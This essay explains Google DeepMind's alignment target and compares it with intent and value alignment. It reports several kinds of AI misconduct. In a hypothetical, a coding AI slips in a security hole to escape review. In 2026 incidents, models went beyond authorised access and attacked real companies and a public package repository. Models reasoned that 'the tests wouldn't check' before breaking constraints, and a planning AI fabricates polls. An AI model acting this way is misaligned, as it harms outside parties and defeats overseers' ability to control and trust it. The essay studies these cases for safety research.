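# Google DeepMind's alignment target: AI that does not knowingly act against its developers' intent

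## What did DeepMind's alignment team say it was aiming at?

The alignment researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, aim to build AI systems that do not knowingly act against their developers' intent. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want it to do, and researchers disagree about how much that should include. Some want a system's conduct to fit human values as a whole. DeepMind's narrower target covers only cases where an AI system has what it needs to recognise that its developers would object to a harmful action, and takes that action anyway. It excludes accidents and harm done by criminals who use an obedient AI as a tool.

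The researchers are mostly concerned with future systems, specifically artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match skilled people across a wide range of mental work. Unlike an ordinary software bug, a very capable system that knows its developers would disapprove of its behavior might adapt to the tests that people run on it.

### The wording, 2022 to 2025

This description of the target first appeared in a job advertisement on May 13, 2022, in which Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving announced openings on two DeepMind teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment. They wrote that the Alignment Team worked on avoiding failures of "intent alignment", the researcher Paul Christiano's term for an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants. They defined a failure as a case where an AI "knowingly acts against the wishes of its designers".

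The Scalable Alignment team aimed more broadly to make capable systems do what humans want, even where humans struggle to know what that is. This included addressing subtle biases and factual errors that an AI could produce without knowing it. So "knowingly" began as part of one team's aim rather than as a policy of the whole laboratory.

The next version came on March 7, 2023, when Shah and Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist on the Alignment Team, posted an outline of the team's strategy. One of their "general hopes" was that the most harmful outcomes happen when the AI "knows" it is doing something its makers don't want, which would let safety work concentrate on that case. (The dates come from a collection of the team's posts, Vika (2022), *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*; Vika is Krakovna's forum name.)

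The 2023 post doesn't define alignment or misalignment in these terms, and it puts "knows" in quotation marks without explaining the word. Krakovna and Shah were betting that the worst harm would come from AI systems knowingly acting against their developers' intent. If the worst disasters came from honest mistakes instead, a team that prevented only knowing violations would be working on the wrong problem. One reader objected in the comments that the plan seemed to rely on a lot of hopes. A member of the team, speaking personally, replied that this particular hope was "pretty clearly true in most doom stories", meaning most accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. That is a claim about scenarios people have written down, which is weaker than a claim about what will happen, though in 2023 there was not much else to go on.

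Krakovna used a slightly different phrase in talks. Tufts University's abstract for *Paradigms of AI alignment* describes AI that does what we want and does "not knowingly act against our interests", and the University of Maryland posted an abstract with the same words. "Interests" is broader than "wishes", since people can want things that are bad for them. But talk abstracts are a poor source of careful definitions, and nothing suggests that Krakovna meant a different target.

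*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) defines misalignment as the case where an AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". Its example is a system that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, even though the system knows they are wrong.

The big change from 2022 is the addition of the word "harm". If a chatbot knowingly ignores its designers' preference for short answers, that is a trivial failure of alignment under the 2022 wording, but under the 2025 wording it counts only if the long answers hurt somebody. The addition suits a paper about harms grave enough to damage humanity as a whole, but the paper does not always apply it. A summary diagram describes misalignment simply as the AI taking actions that it knows the developer didn't intend.

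Changing "designers" to "developer" helps distinguish the developer from the user, though the change looks minor, since Shah and colleagues still write of "system designers" elsewhere in the paper. The paper sorts AI risks into four areas by what drives them, because different causes call for different remedies. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the AI to do harm that the developer did not want. In misalignment, the AI itself is the adversary. A mistake is harm that the AI did not know it would cause, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. The authors warn that the areas overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious human to help it copy itself out of the laboratory.

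All of this puts a lot of weight on "knowingly", and the 2025 authors use the word far more broadly than everyday speech does.

### The threat behind the target

The 2023 post is the fullest early account of why the team cared about this failure in particular. It shared the slides from a talk Krakovna had given at SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, along with a short written summary. She and Shah presented it as work in progress and as the view of the alignment team, without DeepMind's official endorsement. They first titled it "DeepMind alignment team's strategy", which led some readers to think the slides covered all of the team's thinking on the subject. They then renamed it "Some high-level thoughts" on that strategy and added a note saying they regretted the misunderstanding. The absence of a topic from the post is therefore only weak evidence that the team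 had not considered it.

Krakovna and Shah start from a guess that developers will reach AGI by scaling up a foundation model and adjusting it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with only a few more fundamental innovations needed. A foundation model is a large model that has learned general skills from an enormous body of data, typically by predicting the next piece of text. In RLHF, people judge the model's answers, developers build a reward signal from those judgments, and further training pushes the model toward answers that earn more reward.

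They thought such a system would plausibly also be goal-directed and situationally aware. A goal-directed system keeps working coherently toward a goal in new situations, like a coding agent that hits an unfamiliar error and finds another route to the same result. They did not assume that the system would do this in every situation. A situationally aware system understands its own place in the world, for example that it is a program running on a computer and that humans are training it.

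Neither property is bad in itself. Most developers are trying to build a goal-directed system with a good goal. Problems arise if training instils a bad goal, and the team saw two ways that could happen.

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies a flawed training signal while defeating the signal's purpose. In a well-known case, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball, and a human evaluator judged its attempts through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only looked as if it was grasping, because the evaluator mistakenly rewarded it for doing so.

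Goal misgeneralization can happen even when all the feedback is correct. The system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data and goes wrong only in new situations. In the standard example, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin at the end of each level of the video game CoinRun. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level anyway. It could still dodge enemies and clear obstacles, but it had learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin, and nothing in its training had distinguished the two goals.

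Shah and colleagues describe a scenario in which the two combine. A developer trains an AI to write software and rewards it according to how many of its proposed code changes go into use. The AI learns to pursue getting changes accepted rather than writing good code. While human reviewers look closely, it behaves mostly as intended, apart from some shortcuts in places they are unlikely to check. As the developers grow confident, they give the AI more permissions and watch it less. The AI then slips in a change containing a security hole, which later lets it put code into use without review.

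This is a case of deceptive alignment, which the 2025 paper describes as its greatest concern. A deceptively aligned system pursues a long-term goal that it knows differs from what people want, and deliberately takes power away from humans to achieve it. Such a system has a strong incentive to appear well behaved during testing. It is also a clear example of an AI knowingly acting against its developers' intent, which helps explain why the team aimed for AI that does not do this.

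The 2023 outline describes a path to catastrophe. A system that plans toward a bad goal seeks power, since power is useful for almost any goal. Krakovna and Shah expected this to emerge mainly during RLHF and less in the original foundation model, because RLHF tends to make models more goal-directed and its tasks reward planning. Developers fail to notice, partly because the system hides its aims and partly because interpretability, the study of how models work internally, is hard. The people in charge may also fail to understand in time if society dismisses the early warnings. Krakovna and Shah considered goal misgeneralization slightly more to blame than the other technical cause.

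Researchers outside DeepMind described a similar scenario. In Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), AGIs trained like today's most capable models learn to deceive for reward, acquire misaligned goals that carry over to new settings, and pursue those goals by seeking power.

Specification gaming is common, and there is some evidence that it can lead to worse behavior. Shah and colleagues point to an experiment in which models trained in settings that allowed minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went on to tamper with their own code and rewrite their reward function. But as of April 2025, Shah and colleagues knew of no case in which goal misgeneralization had produced a long-term goal, which the catastrophic scenario requires.

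### Training as a path

Krakovna and Shah explained their approach with a picture of the space of all models that training could produce. Red regions contain highly competent, misaligned models that cause catastrophic harm, while blue regions contain equally competent models that don't. Training follows a path that starts in a grey area, where the model is not yet dangerous, and "by default" ends in a red region. The team wanted to find a key point along the path, such as a moment when training rewarded deception, and apply a technique there that would turn the path toward blue.

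The plan is to apply the alignment technique while the model is still in the grey area and cannot reliably outwit anyone. This answers the common objection that a misaligned superintelligence would outwit any technique its makers tried. At that stage the developers can also restart training, choose exactly what data the model sees, and try to examine and edit its beliefs. The team member who replied to critics in the comments accepted that the plan then depends entirely on the model never entering the red area. They thought that catching more early examples of deception made staying out of it more likely, but expected "vehement disagreement" on that point.

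Another reader asked what would keep a blue model from turning red later. The reply was that an aligned model would have its own incentive to preserve its goals, but would need human help to extend them correctly to new situations. This hope is reasonable but assumes that the model's goals were already good and that people can still tell when it needs help.

### Is misalignment the default?

Shah later gave an interview that fits poorly with the red ending. The host, Wiblin, says it was recorded on December 4, 2025, and the directory Play Podcasts says 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with a podcast, released it on June 2, 2026. By then Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and he stressed that the opinions were his alone. He said he knew of no "particularly compelling argument" that catastrophic misalignment is "the thing that happens by default". He did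 find it plausible, and thought this justified a large effort to prevent it.

His main reason was that he expected reinforcement learning to run on tasks lasting a week or a month at most. Shah agreed that developers could easily train a model to deceive without meaning to, but he thought the natural prediction was a model that cheats for a high score within that span. Taking over the world makes sense only as a step toward a much longer-term goal. Shah knew of no argument that ruled out deceptive habits generalizing from short tasks to long ones, but he didn't think one should expect it. He also told 80,000 Hours that many of the underlying problems, such as the difficulty of overseeing very capable systems, would show up early enough for people to work on them. He did not find the good behaviour of existing models very reassuring, because they were not yet as capable as the systems that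 worried him.

Most of the 2023 outline is compatible with this. Its threat model explicitly described only the most likely way for AI to cause an existential catastrophe if one happens, and the team declined to say how likely that was overall. The team also rejected several of the most pessimistic claims of the time, including that people could not possibly cooperate to slow AGI down, and ended by saying they saw some reasons for optimism.

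The sentence about the path ending in the red has no such condition. "By default" there probably means "if nobody applies an alignment technique", since applying one is the next step in the picture. But in his argument about short tasks, Shah does not expect ordinary training to produce a catastrophically misaligned model, even without a special remedy. Taken literally, the two statements still conflict.

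Shah probably had not changed his mind. In a much earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he said that he "partially" endorsed arguments that AI would be safe by default. His first-author 2025 paper is also close to his later view. In it, Shah and colleagues rate it very likely that models will become able to plan toward goals as they improve, and they call specification gaming hard to avoid. They rate the remaining step, in which goal misgeneralization yields an unwanted long-term goal, as "very unlikely to plausible", depending on the model and how people use it. The 2023 picture was probably a teaching device from a team talk, drawn to show where to intervene and not worded as a forecast.

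## When does an AI "know" that it is acting against its developer's intent?

Researchers disagree about whether a neural network knows anything in the way a person does, so Shah and colleagues define "knowingly" in terms of causes. Under their full definition, an AI system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the system's designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or its training process. An extrinsic reason is a factor in the outside world that the system had no access to.

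A factor counts as intrinsic if a probe could detect it, even if the model could never put it into words. A probe is a small separate model trained to read a particular piece of information from activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. Shah and colleagues compare such factors to unconscious biases, which can change a person's decision without the person being able to describe them.

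A probe can show only that a piece of information is present in the model, but the definition also requires that the harm happened because of that information. For example, a chatbot's activations may well encode a guess at the user's age in most conversations, but that doesn't make every answer ageist.

Intrinsic reasons have two sources. The inputs to training can be wrong, for example if the data contain errors or the reward function rewards the wrong behaviour. Or the model's "cognition", meaning its beliefs, goals and other processing, can be flawed for another reason, such as inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the two sources may be hard to separate. Bad rewards, for instance, are one of the main causes of bad goals.

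### How the definition sorts particular cases

The mildest example of misalignment in the paper is a biased loan model. Automated systems that help lenders make decisions have often rejected a disproportionate number of applicants from minority groups. Shah and colleagues suggest that the intrinsic reason is a part of the model that changes its evaluation according to the applicant's protected status, such as race. They list this only as flawed cognition, although lending records shaped by past discrimination would be an obvious faulty input too. The lender would not endorse either reason, so the model counts as "knowing" that it is acting against its developer's intent.

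An assistant that flatters its users also counts, for the same reason. In one cited experiment, users asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned whether they liked the argument. The model's evaluation agreed with the user's view 80% of the time. During training, human raters may have rewarded answers that matched their own opinions, and part of the model may now infer how the user feels instead of checking whether the argument is correct.

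One unusual case is a system that trades stocks. In training, it is rewarded for making money and penalized if its overseers catch it trading on inside information, so in effect it is rewarded for undetected fraud. Training might then select for a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it has forgotten the fraudulent step. Google DeepMind still counts this as misalignment, because the belief comes from bad rewards and because some part of the model may still track whether an action will get caught. Otherwise, a developer could make a system count as aligned by training it to deceive itself.

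Suppose an AI tells a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and hasn't said so. The harm depends on a fact about the user's surroundings that the AI never received, so the reason is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake. The same is true if an AI designs a new chemical compound on request and the compound's chemistry makes it destructive in a way the AI did not foresee.

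Some of the paper's other examples are less clear. In one, an AI took a sarcastic suggestion seriously and advised people to put glue on pizza to make the cheese stick. The paper classes this as a mistake. The system had the relevant text but missed the sarcasm. But if a probe could have found "this is sarcasm" in the system's activations, and it passed the advice on anyway, the case would look much more like misalignment. The classification therefore depends on the model's internal state, which nobody can determine from the answer alone.

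### Is that still "knowing"?

This sense of "know" is broader than the everyday one. People wouldn't ordinarily say that a loan-scoring formula knows it is discriminating, and the trading system believes the opposite of what it supposedly knows. Shah and colleagues concede in a footnote that their notion of knowledge is "very expansive". It includes "instinctive" biases and harm that the model doesn't try to hide.

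DeepMind has also used "knowingly" more narrowly. The abstract of *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* describes scheming as pursuing a misaligned objective "knowingly and deceptively". The paper tests whether models can work out their own situation and get around oversight, two abilities a schemer would need. A loan model has neither ability, yet it can be misaligned under the 2025 definition.

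The wide sense fits what at least one member of the team meant in 2023. The reader who objected to the team's "general hopes" thought the hope about knowing harm relied on something like common-sense morality as a check. The reader expected a strong AI to find a way around that check, perhaps by convincing itself or its overseers that all was well. The team member replied that an AI looking for such a way is already in the situation the team wants to detect and stop. They granted that detection might fail and claimed only that the relevant facts are there to find. This claim is very close to the later idea of an intrinsic reason.

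That reply defends the hope partly by making it easier to satisfy. If "knowing" covers everything from an attempted takeover to a skewed credit score, it will include more disasters, and the hope is more likely to be true. But the hope was meant to narrow down the safety work, and it does so less when "knowing" is defined this broadly.

Under this definition, the causes of misalignment lie in the system, so Shah and colleagues argue that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment on a given input. Assessing a mistake also requires examining the setting, because studying a chatbot won't reveal that its user is at a funeral. The team's research on oversight relies on this difference.

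### Why leave mistakes out?

Shah and colleagues concentrate on knowing harm because mistakes involve no adversary searching for gaps in a defence. They reason that where people already defend against attackers, those defences should also stop accidental harm. Elsewhere, as in heavy industry, ordinary safety engineering has made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely. They expect the same practices to work about as well on AI errors, provided that people keep applying them, so they leave mistakes out of the rest of the paper. They acknowledge that severe harm is rare partly because they set such a high bar for "severe".

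The remedies they list are familiar ones:

- Developers can make AI systems more capable, since many mistakes come from a lack of skill or information.
- Governments and companies can keep AI out of settings where a few wrong actions could be disastrous. American and Chinese leaders have affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Engineers can put a "shield" between the AI and the world, which checks that each action is safe before it happens. An AI system for cooling data centres worked this way.
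- Companies can raise the stakes in stages, fixing problems as they go, as they have done with self-driving cars.

The argument is reasonable, but it depends partly on the paper's definitions. The paper counts harm as a mistake only if it comes from a fairly short sequence of outputs. It classifies harm that builds up slowly through many systems and institutions as a structural risk, and leaving out these slower harms makes accidents seem less worrying.

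A bigger problem is that the argument doesn't fit the wide sense of "know". A biased loan model is not an adversary either. A bank can test for the bias by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's race, which is the sort of ordinary testing that should limit the harm from mistakes. Shah and colleagues accept that misalignment is easier to identify and address when the system has no long-term goal. Their reason for worrying more about misalignment than about mistakes therefore applies mainly to systems that actively work against their overseers, and the definition covers many more systems than those.

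They also name two settings where a mistake could plausibly cause severe harm. The first is original research, where an AI might develop a dangerous technology without realising the danger. Their example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that life normally uses. Scientists have already warned about it, but without that warning, an AI might have created it in good faith. The second is the military, where competition could push governments to deploy AI despite the extreme stakes.

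The research exception is a problem for the target because it includes the destructive compound. Greater capability might help an AI foresee what a compound will do, but it also lets the AI invent compounds whose effects are harder to foresee. An AI that never knowingly causes harm could still create a destructive compound without knowing what it would do.

### Recklessness in the 2026 incidents

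In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Four Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises built by an outside firm. In each exercise, a model was asked to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had given it access.

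In July, Anthropic described the incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets after mistaking them for part of a simulation. Under DeepMind's definition, such attacks sound like mistakes. By September, Anthropic regretted having drawn strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said it believed, and it now saw two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

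In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. To test whether it could have known they were real, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident individually, without the history. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to be a sign of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly stated this only three times, after about 1% of its actions.

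Anthropic also rewound the record to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, edited it to make the internet look more obviously real, and reran the model from there. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went outside the exercise stayed at roughly 45%. A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the planned upload every time, although in 22% of reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do it.

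In ordinary language, this is recklessness rather than knowledge. A reckless driver sees that somebody might get hurt and speeds up anyway, without knowing that anybody will. If "knowingly" had its usual meaning, Mythos 5 probably would not have violated the DeepMind target, at least during the long stretches in which it expressed confidence that everything was fake. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. But Anthropic also used a tool that turns activations into short descriptions, which is broadly similar to the probe test. Of 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated, 44 came with a description indicating that it was real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, though, and Anthropic treated the result as inconclusive on its own.

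The 2025 definition gives a clearer answer because it doesn't require deciding what Mythos 5 really believed. The open internet connection was an extrinsic cause, but the slanted reading of the evidence and the readiness to proceed under doubt came from the model itself, and its developers did not endorse them, so the incident counts as misalignment. Training probably contributed too. Anthropic had tried tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a problem was impossible, then released a version of Mythos 5 trained without them, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now thinks this decision was a mistake and likely helped make the model unusually misaligned.

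This solution makes it harder to separate mistakes from misalignment, because carelessness is also a property of a model. By the paper's account, the power-grid agent that overloads a line makes a mistake, but a more careful agent might have asked about maintenance first. If failing to ask counts as an intrinsic reason, the overloaded line becomes misalignment, and so might the destructive compound if the AI skipped an obvious safety test. Only the clause about what designers would endorse still separates the two categories. Designers would presumably accept a chatbot that tells jokes without first asking every user about funerals, but they would not accept a grid operator that never checks the maintenance log. For cases in between, somebody has to decide how much checking is reasonable, because the definition doesn't specify it.

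### What models admit when asked

To act knowingly against a developer's intent, a system has to know both what the developer wants and what it is doing. Claude Opus 4.7 met only the second condition when it attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic's researchers paused the record at various points and questioned the model. 89% of its answers described the company as real, and 75% claimed that it had authorisation. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged in every case that it did not. Without such questions, it raised the issue of ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. However, adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate at which it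 engaged with the real site from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was reading without changing anything.

An unreleased research model was similarly frank after it spent a long time testing whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica. When asked whether its reasoning had been biased, it at least partly agreed every time and fully agreed in 60% of its answers. Mythos 5 admitted bias only about 23% of the time when asked right after a key step in its own incident. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when asked in a private note that operators would not read (27%) than when asked otherwise (13%).

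The confessions don't prove that the models knew all along, because Anthropic found that the wording of a question changed the answers. A model that says it has permission and then takes it back one question later may be following the questioner's lead, like the sycophantic assistant. The models could work out what their developers wanted when prompted, which is enough for the "in principle" part of DeepMind's test, but their answers don't show that they were making this judgment while they worked.

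Better evidence of knowing in the ordinary sense comes from models' unprompted reasoning during training. Anthropic used an AI classifier to look for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then broke it. The classifier flagged between 1.7% and 4.1% of episodes across five models and three stages of training. The most common argument in Mythos 5's flagged episodes, at 42%, was that the tests wouldn't check. In one example, the model accepted that a step was technically a violation but went ahead because only the final file would be graded. The violations were mostly minor, and many wouldn't meet the 2025 definition because they harmed nobody, but they do look like an AI knowingly doing something that its developers don't want.

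### Google's verdict on Gemini

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini got into three companies' systems in May 2026 during an exercise run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model had internet access it was not supposed to have. It stopped once it realised the companies were real.

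Google did not regard the incident as misalignment. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays earlier press reports, quotes the company calling it "mistaken identity". Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model "acted appropriately". Google gave this classification as its reason for not disclosing the incident before the *Wall Street Journal* contacted it.

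Under the DeepMind team's definition, Google may well be right. The shared name and the open connection were both extrinsic, and a developer would want the model to stop. But Opus 4.7 had almost the same excuse, and Anthropic still called its behaviour reckless because it carried on after recognising a real company. The main evidence in Gemini's favour is that it stopped, and one good decision is weak evidence. Anthropic's research model also stopped when it recognised a real company, yet when Anthropic reran that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The definition also covers the period before Gemini stopped, so it matters whether the model already had enough information to tell that the sites were real when it entered them.

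## How does the target differ from intent alignment and value alignment?

In a 2022 job advertisement, DeepMind presented its target as a way to define Christiano's "intent alignment" more precisely. The two standards give the same result in most of the cases that worry researchers, such as an AI that deceives its overseers, but they differ on idle systems, ingrained biases and whose wishes count. Defenders of value alignment want more than either standard requires, because they think an AI can serve somebody's intent perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

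### Christiano's definition

In April 2018 Christiano proposed that an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He had in mind a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect and still be aligned, because the definition covers motives, not knowledge or skill.

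Suppose an assistant goes to buy apples because it thinks the operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Philosophers would distinguish two readings of "trying to do what the operator wants". On the *de re* reading, the assistant fails because the operator wants oranges and it isn't trying to get oranges. On the *de dicto* reading, it is trying to get whatever the operator wants, but is mistaken about what that is. Christiano chose the *de dicto* reading, so he counts the assistant as aligned. An aligned assistant would also try to judge when to ask the operator which fruit to buy, though it could misjudge that too.

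Christiano called his own definition "extremely imprecise". It isn't clear exactly what "trying" means for a neural network, and a network isn't necessarily trying to achieve its training objective. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but that doesn't make reproductive success each person's goal. Christiano thought "what the operator wants" was even harder to define.

### Motivation and competence

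Researchers had usually split the problem into defining the behaviour they wanted and getting a system to optimise for that definition. Replying in the comments, Shah read Christiano as splitting it instead into motivation (building an AI that is trying to do what people want) and competence (making it good enough to succeed). He liked this split mainly because it put the urgent difficulty in motivation. A well-motivated AI could still make mistakes, but he thought those were much less likely to cause human extinction.

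He also expected small errors in motivation to matter less. A powerful system that optimises for a slightly wrong definition of a good outcome can produce terrible results, but a slightly flawed motive might do little damage, because a system that is mostly trying to help should also mostly accept correction. People can already have the right motivation. Shah could easily imagine a human sincerely trying to help him, but not one who could work out the best possible behaviour for his goals. He admitted that the new split was informal and that little research had used it.

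Another commenter, Wei Dai, thought the split was useful but objected that it moved urgent problems from "alignment" to "competence", implying they mattered less. These problems included helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. Dai also worried that well-meaning AIs might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or might produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

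Shah answered that a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. He was less optimistic about manipulation, which takes skill to resist, though that problem seemed further away to him. Dai doubted that the plan would work even for the easier part, because a system that doesn't know what people value can't tell which actions are high-impact.

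Christiano conceded part of the objection. He had written that he disliked broader definitions partly because they included much less urgent problems, and he now said he shouldn't have written that. He thought it was bad to use a definition to set research priorities by stealth. But he kept his definition because he wanted to discuss the problems separately. He also said it wasn't obvious that alignment should come first.

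Christiano was still worried about Dai's sort of problem in December 2021, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for a podcast. Among the dangers outside alignment, he was most scared that AI would disrupt the way humanity works out what it wants. If that process went wrong, people might end up content with their new values, and nobody would notice the mistake.

Dai's objection also applies to the DeepMind target, because an AI that sincerely offers a bad but persuasive moral argument doesn't know that it is doing harm. Shah and colleagues describe a related danger, in which everyone relies on the same assistant for moral decisions and society's values stop changing. They count it among the structural risks that their paper leaves to other work.

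### Intent and impact

Six months before the job advertisement, Shah defined alignment without the word "knowingly". In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021), he described alignment failures as cases where an AI competently does something its designers did not intend. His example was a calendar assistant that starts sending emails on its user's behalf when nobody wanted it to.

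He then separated intent alignment from what he called impact alignment. An AI might press a big red button because it believes this will bring "happiness and sunshine", when the button launches nuclear weapons. This is a failure of impact alignment, which depends only on whether the AI's actual behaviour was what its designers intended. It is not a failure of intent alignment, because the AI was trying to do the right thing.

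Shah said impact alignment is obviously what people care about in the end. He worked on intent alignment anyway because he thought that what a system is trying to do and whether it can do it were naturally separate research problems. The DeepMind target treats the button the same way intent alignment does, unless some part of the model had worked out what the button really did.

### Four differences from Christiano's standard

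Christiano requires a good motive, while DeepMind only rules out a type of failure. A system that ignores every request and does nothing fails Christiano's test because it isn't trying to do what anybody wants, but it passes DeepMind's because it isn't knowingly harming anyone. A safety team can tolerate this result, since companies have plenty of commercial reasons to fix a useless product. The result is harder to accept when people depend on the system. If a hospital's monitoring AI recognises that a patient is getting worse and raises no alarm, it is unclear whether its silence counts as one of the harmful "outputs" in the 2025 definition.

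Christiano's test also concerns what the system is trying to do, while DeepMind's concerns what it knows. Knowledge is probably easier to investigate than intent, because researchers can at least look for information inside a model. But DeepMind's broad sense of "know" makes its target stricter than Christiano's in some cases. Christiano allows an aligned AI to make moral and psychological errors, so he could call a biased loan model aligned but flawed if it was trying to be fair. DeepMind's definition counts that model as misaligned whether or not it was trying to be fair.

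The two standards can also depend on different people's intent. Christiano's operator is whoever the AI works for, which for a chatbot would often be the user. If a hacker asks for help attacking a power station, an AI aligned with the hacker would help, while an AI that meets the DeepMind target would refuse if it knew the developer objected.

Putting the developer first is less attractive when the developer wants something bad for the user. A companion app that keeps lonely people talking for as long as possible meets the DeepMind target if its developer designed it to do that. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers of such assistants owe their users the duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour that a trustee owes a beneficiary. Developers control an assistant's personality, memory and engagement settings, and users rely on it without being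 able to check whose interests it serves. In Lange's view, a developer can breach these duties even if no user is harmed.

The last difference is that, under the 2025 wording, an AI is misaligned only if it causes "harm". Shah's calendar assistant fails Christiano's test if it sends those emails on purpose, but it fails DeepMind's only if the emails harm somebody. An AI can also refuse an unethical order without being misaligned, as long as the refusal harms nobody. Under the 2022 wording, that refusal would have been a failure.

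### The case for values

People who defend value alignment start from the possibility that the intent itself is bad. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel, compares six things that an AI could be aligned with. The simplest is instructions, but an AI can easily satisfy these in a way that the person giving them didn't intend. For example, researchers trained an agent to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

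Intentions are a better target than literal instructions, and Gabriel thought researchers were right to try to close the gap between what people say and what they mean. But people can intend things that are irrational, misinformed or cruel. A fast-moving system will also face choices that nobody has formed any intention about.

An AI could instead infer preferences from people's behaviour. However, addicts choose things that harm them, some people want to hurt others, and people who have lived with deprivation may have learned to want less than they deserve. Asking what a person would want if they were rational and fully informed corrects for their errors, but some people might still want to hurt others.

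A fifth option is to serve people's objective interests, such as health, education and autonomy. Gabriel saw much merit in this, but stealing may be in somebody's interest and still be wrong. He therefore turned finally to values, where the AI does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it.

Moral principles can still leave people free to direct an AI as they intend, within limits. For example, John Stuart Mill's principle lets people do as they wish unless they harm others. Moral principles can also protect those who never give the AI instructions, including animals and future generations.

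The main difficulty with value alignment is deciding whose values to use. Gabriel wanted a fair way to choose principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept on reflection, rather than trying to find the true moral theory and program it in. He also distinguished a minimalist aim of tying AI to some plausible set of values and avoiding unsafe outcomes from a maximalist aim of following the best values for society as a whole.

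Later work gave more attention to conflicts between people. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relationship between the AI, the user, the developer and society. An assistant can go wrong by favouring one of them too much, for instance by manipulating a user to serve the developer's goals. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling argue that alignment with human intentions gives an AI too little guidance when several parties have a stake, and that the usual justification for this approach is of the wrong kind. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) is more favourable to the approach and suggests that following intentions may be an important stepping stone.

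Value alignment has its own problems. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice, and proposes defining values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those they use only as a means to something else. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examined crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. They concluded that none of these methods can justify or legitimise an AI's answers to questions on which reasonable people disagree.

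The DeepMind team can work on its target without settling any of this. Shah and colleagues hope that techniques for aligning models to arbitrary targets will let governments regulate models according to even fuzzy specifications. This is similar to what Gabriel called the "simple thesis", that researchers can solve the technical problem first and load the values later. He doubted it, because the training method might favour some values over others. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward, much as a utilitarian maximises happiness, and it may be hard to make a system trained this way respect rights. That worry is somewhat weaker than it was in 2020, because language models can now follow a moral argument in ordinary words, though reliably acting on one is harder.

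### Four cases under three standards

An example in the 2025 paper tests all three standards. An AI system helping to plan a new city wants every neighbourhood to have the same layout, which it considers optimal. It persuades the planners to agree, fabricates polls that show public support and hides negative feedback. It knows that most people wouldn't like the plan. Shah and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally have rewarded the system for changing people's minds.

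| Case | DeepMind target (2025) | Christiano's intent alignment | Value alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges | Passes: an honest and harmless mistake | Passes: it is trying to get what the operator wants | Passes: the error breaks no moral principle |
| A system does nothing | Passes | Fails: it isn't trying to help | Passes on the minimalist view, fails on the maximalist one |
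| An obedient system serves a developer with bad aims | Passes | Passes, if the developer is the operator | Fails |
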